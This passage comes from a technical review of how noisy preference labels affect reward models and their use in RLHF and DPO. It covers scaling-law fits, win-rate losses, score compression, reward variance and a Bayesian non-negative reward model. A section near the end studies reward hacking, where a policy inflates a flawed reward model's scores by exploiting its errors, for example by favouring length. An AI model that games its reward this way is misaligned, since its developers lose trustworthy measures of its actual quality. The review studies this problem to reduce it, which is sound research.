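Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied noise over a much wider range of dataset sizes. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores for 300,000 pairs of responses. The higher-scoring response always won in the noiseless version, while in the noisy version they drew each winner at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. They trained small Qwen3 reward models on between 600 and 300,000 pairs for one pass through the data. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and they recorded the largest gain in true reward.

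Their theory predicts that this gain grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as long as the drift from the starting model isn't the limiting factor. The formula fitted the results well without noise and slightly less well with it:

| Reward model | R² without noise | R² with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.989 | 0.963 |

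The trend persisted, but for the smaller noisy model a formula using log M fitted marginally better (R² of 0.954, where 1 is a perfect fit), so its results can't establish the trend's exact form. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise and show the predicted trend clearly.

A good fit doesn't mean that the noise was harmless, because R² describes the shape of the curve and not its height. The law does imply that adding or losing a given number of labels matters less in a larger dataset. Suppose that noise made each of the 300,000 labels worth a ninth of a clean one, which is about what 33.6% random flips would do to evenly split preferences. The noise would then cancel about a third of the improvement from expanding the data from 600 pairs to 300,000.

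The real loss may have been smaller, because the reversed labels came from Bradley-Terry probabilities and so were mostly on pairs with similar scores. The ordinary loss function is the right one for such labels. The models were also trained on each pair only once, so they had little opportunity to benefit from memorizing it. The study doesn't report training accuracy, but nothing in it suggests overfitting or underfitting.

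### Is it overfitting or underfitting?

There is stronger evidence that preference models overfit noisy labels than that noise leaves them underfitted. The reward models in Wang, Zheng et al. and Zhu et al. began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and the ordinal model's 30-point gap between training and test pairs appeared after several passes. But overfitting seems to require repeated passes over the same pairs. In studies that train for only one or two passes, most of the damage comes from lost information.

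There are only hints of underfitting. Duan and colleagues trained their own Bayesian model with a learning rate five times that of the ordinary reward models. With no added noise, it passed 71.75% accuracy on held-out pairs after a quarter of a pass through the training data, a level the ordinary models had difficulty reaching after one and a half passes. The ordinary models may have been underfitted because they learned too slowly, but that would be caused by their settings rather than by noise.

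### What noise does to win rates

Gao and colleagues measured how label noise affects DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences. They trained a model with 770 million parameters to write summaries or helpful replies. The starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels, to which they added noise at rates from 5% to 50%. The same reward model also scored the results, and the win rate is how often the trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

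According to their abstract, raising the noise rate by ten percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 percentage points. That figure is an upper limit. The win rate fell by 20 to 30 points only when the noise rate was already above 40%, where ten more points leave almost no information in the labels. Below 30% noise, another ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50% it lost more often than it won.

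Lost information would explain the steep decline near 50% noise, because the number of labels needed for a given precision rises ever faster as the noise rate approaches 50%. The win rate may also hide some of the damage at lower noise rates, because it measures how often a response is better but not by how much.

Random flips, Bradley-Terry draws and the errors of an imperfect reward model did similar harm at the same noise rate, but filtering didn't help with all three. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs in which one response had at least an 80% chance of being preferred, which removed more than half the data. This improved the win rate when the noise came from Bradley-Terry draws or reward-model errors, which mostly affect close calls. It didn't help with random flips, which are equally likely in every pair. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so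 a developer with only an approximate reward model would probably benefit less.

They also tried two standard remedies for overfitting. A higher β, which is meant to keep DPO closer to the starting model, didn't reduce the damage and sometimes added to it. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate. If memorized errors had been the main problem, at least one of these remedies should probably have helped. Their failure is only modest evidence against overfitting, because a higher β restrains DPO weakly when the labels are hard.

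### Compressed scores and the penalty for drifting

Random label flips compress a reward model's scores, but a system that returns the highest-scoring of several responses will still pick the same one if their order doesn't change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for this kind of selection, however small the gaps between its scores.

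Reinforcement learning does depend on the gaps, because it weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing response y, r(y) the response's score and τ the weight of the penalty. As Aouad and colleagues note, the best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ).

If one response scores m higher than another, training therefore multiplies its odds against the other by e^(m/τ). For example, if the starting model writes two responses equally often, the better one scores 2 higher, and τ is 1, the trained policy writes the better response 88% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the lead to about 1, and the policy then writes the better response only 73% of the time. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but with a smaller lead, the penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

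Halving τ brings the better response back to about 88%. A fixed limit on total drift would also solve the problem in this example, because training could continue until the policy reached the limit, whatever the scale of the scores. Standardizing the rewards has a similar effect.

These remedies only partly work, because flipped labels shrink large gaps more than small ones. When 20% of labels are flipped, a gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a gap of 4 becomes 1.32. Halving τ then makes them act like gaps of 1.14 and 2.64, so the policy responds slightly too strongly to small gaps and much too weakly to large ones.

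Compression also appears outside language models. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that learned rewards in simulated walking tasks bunched toward the middle of the range. Policies based on them scored lower than policies based on the true rewards. The learned rewards also missed much of the true pattern, so compression was probably not the only cause of the lower scores.

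### Low reward variance and slow learning

Compressed scores can slow reinforcement learning as well as change the policy it produces. Razin and colleagues analyze the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses that the current language model is likely to write. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely, so if all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero.

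Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that is small at the start can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too. Raising the expected reward by a given amount therefore takes time at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Halving every score divides V by four and raises this lower limit by a factor of about 1.6. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own score.

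To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several rewards, all normalized to the same scale. An existing reward model defined the true reward. They trained other reward models on responses from the language model, the UltraFeedback dataset, or both. They also made a version of the true reward that ranked all responses correctly but separated them less.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
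|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True order, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with perfect accuracy but low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first few passes, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. On UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy across the rewards tested. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed reward, and Razin and colleagues don't regard accuracy as harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

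None of these reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels, so the link to label noise is an inference. Uniform shrinkage would have disappeared when the team normalized the scores. Uneven shrinkage might help a little, because the small gaps between a language model's typical responses would take up more of the scale after normalization. Noise would slow learning more seriously if it kept the reward model from learning what distinguishes those responses.

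### Are cautious rewards harder to exploit?

High reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward is right. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increases in the scores it gave, but not larger increases in the true reward. Raising a reward model's score by exploiting its mistakes is called *reward hacking*.

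Cautious scores reduce the effect of such mistakes on the policy. Suppose that a language model writes a bad response 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 6 points above everything else. With τ = 1, the best policy writes it 80% of the time. If more cautious scoring cuts the lead to 3 points, the policy writes it 17% of the time. But the same caution would also make the policy write a truly excellent response less often. If all scores are equally cautious, a developer could get much the same result by raising the penalty. Caution is more useful when it applies mainly to scores that are likely to be wrong.

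Iterative Data Smoothing is one attempt at this, and true reward kept rising under it in simulations where it fell under an ordinary reward model. Duan and colleagues redesign the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model adds up many internal features with positive or negative weights. Theirs, the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), computes

r = Σ θ_k · Φ_k,

where θ_k is how strongly a response activates factor k and Φ_k is that factor's weight, shared by all responses. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each of them instead of a single value, and part of the loss pulls these distributions toward ones that favor values near zero. The hope is that shortcuts such as rewarding length will end up with almost no weight.

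The next table compares BNRM with an ordinary reward model and a label-smoothed one. Each cell gives RewardBench accuracy first without added noise, then with 25% of the training labels flipped.

| Base model and training pairs | Ordinary | Label smoothing | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% → 61.1% | 61.1% → 65.8% | 72.5% → 67.6% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% → 67.3% | 70.6% → 66.8% | 73.2% → 70.5% |
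| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% → 67.5% | 76.6% → 74.7% | 79.7% → 80.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% → 76.4% | 79.2% → 78.4% | 79.5% → 79.5% |

BNRM was the most accurate in every row, with or without noise. But in both Gemma 2B rows, the flips reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary model's. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, BNRM lost 1.4 to 2.6 points and the ordinary model lost 2.1 to 3.3. Most of BNRM's advantage under noise was therefore present without noise too. Duan and colleagues report that, in a separate test, BNRM trained with 40% flips roughly matched an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% flips, but this could also reflect BNRM's higher accuracy without noise.

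Label smoothing beat the ordinary loss under noise in three of four rows. In one row, its score rose 4.7 points when the team added noise, which suggests that scores vary a lot by chance between training runs.

It is also unclear how much of BNRM's advantage comes from its Bayesian design. The higher learning rate could account for part of it. The loss term that pulls values toward zero has a weight of 0.00001, and cutting that weight to a tenth changed RewardBench accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.7%.

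The evidence on reward hacking is more encouraging. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.49 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with BNRM. Duan and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the choices with a separate reward model. As the number of responses grew, the ordinary model's own scores rose the most, but the separate model rated its choices the lowest and BNRM's the highest. This kind of selection depends only on the order of the scores, so BNRM must have ranked the responses better rather than just scored them more cautiously.

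The results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Duan and colleagues used BNRM to train two language models with PPO and report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 and 6.6 points. Averaging the individual benchmark scores in the same table gives gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2 points. More than half of the larger gain came from a single trivia test, and on the second language model, four of the five rival reward models produced higher averages than BNRM.

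Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first language model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of judgments and the original's in 31%. The comparison didn't include a language model trained with an ordinary reward model. Neither the PPO experiments nor the test with 405 responses used labels with added noise.
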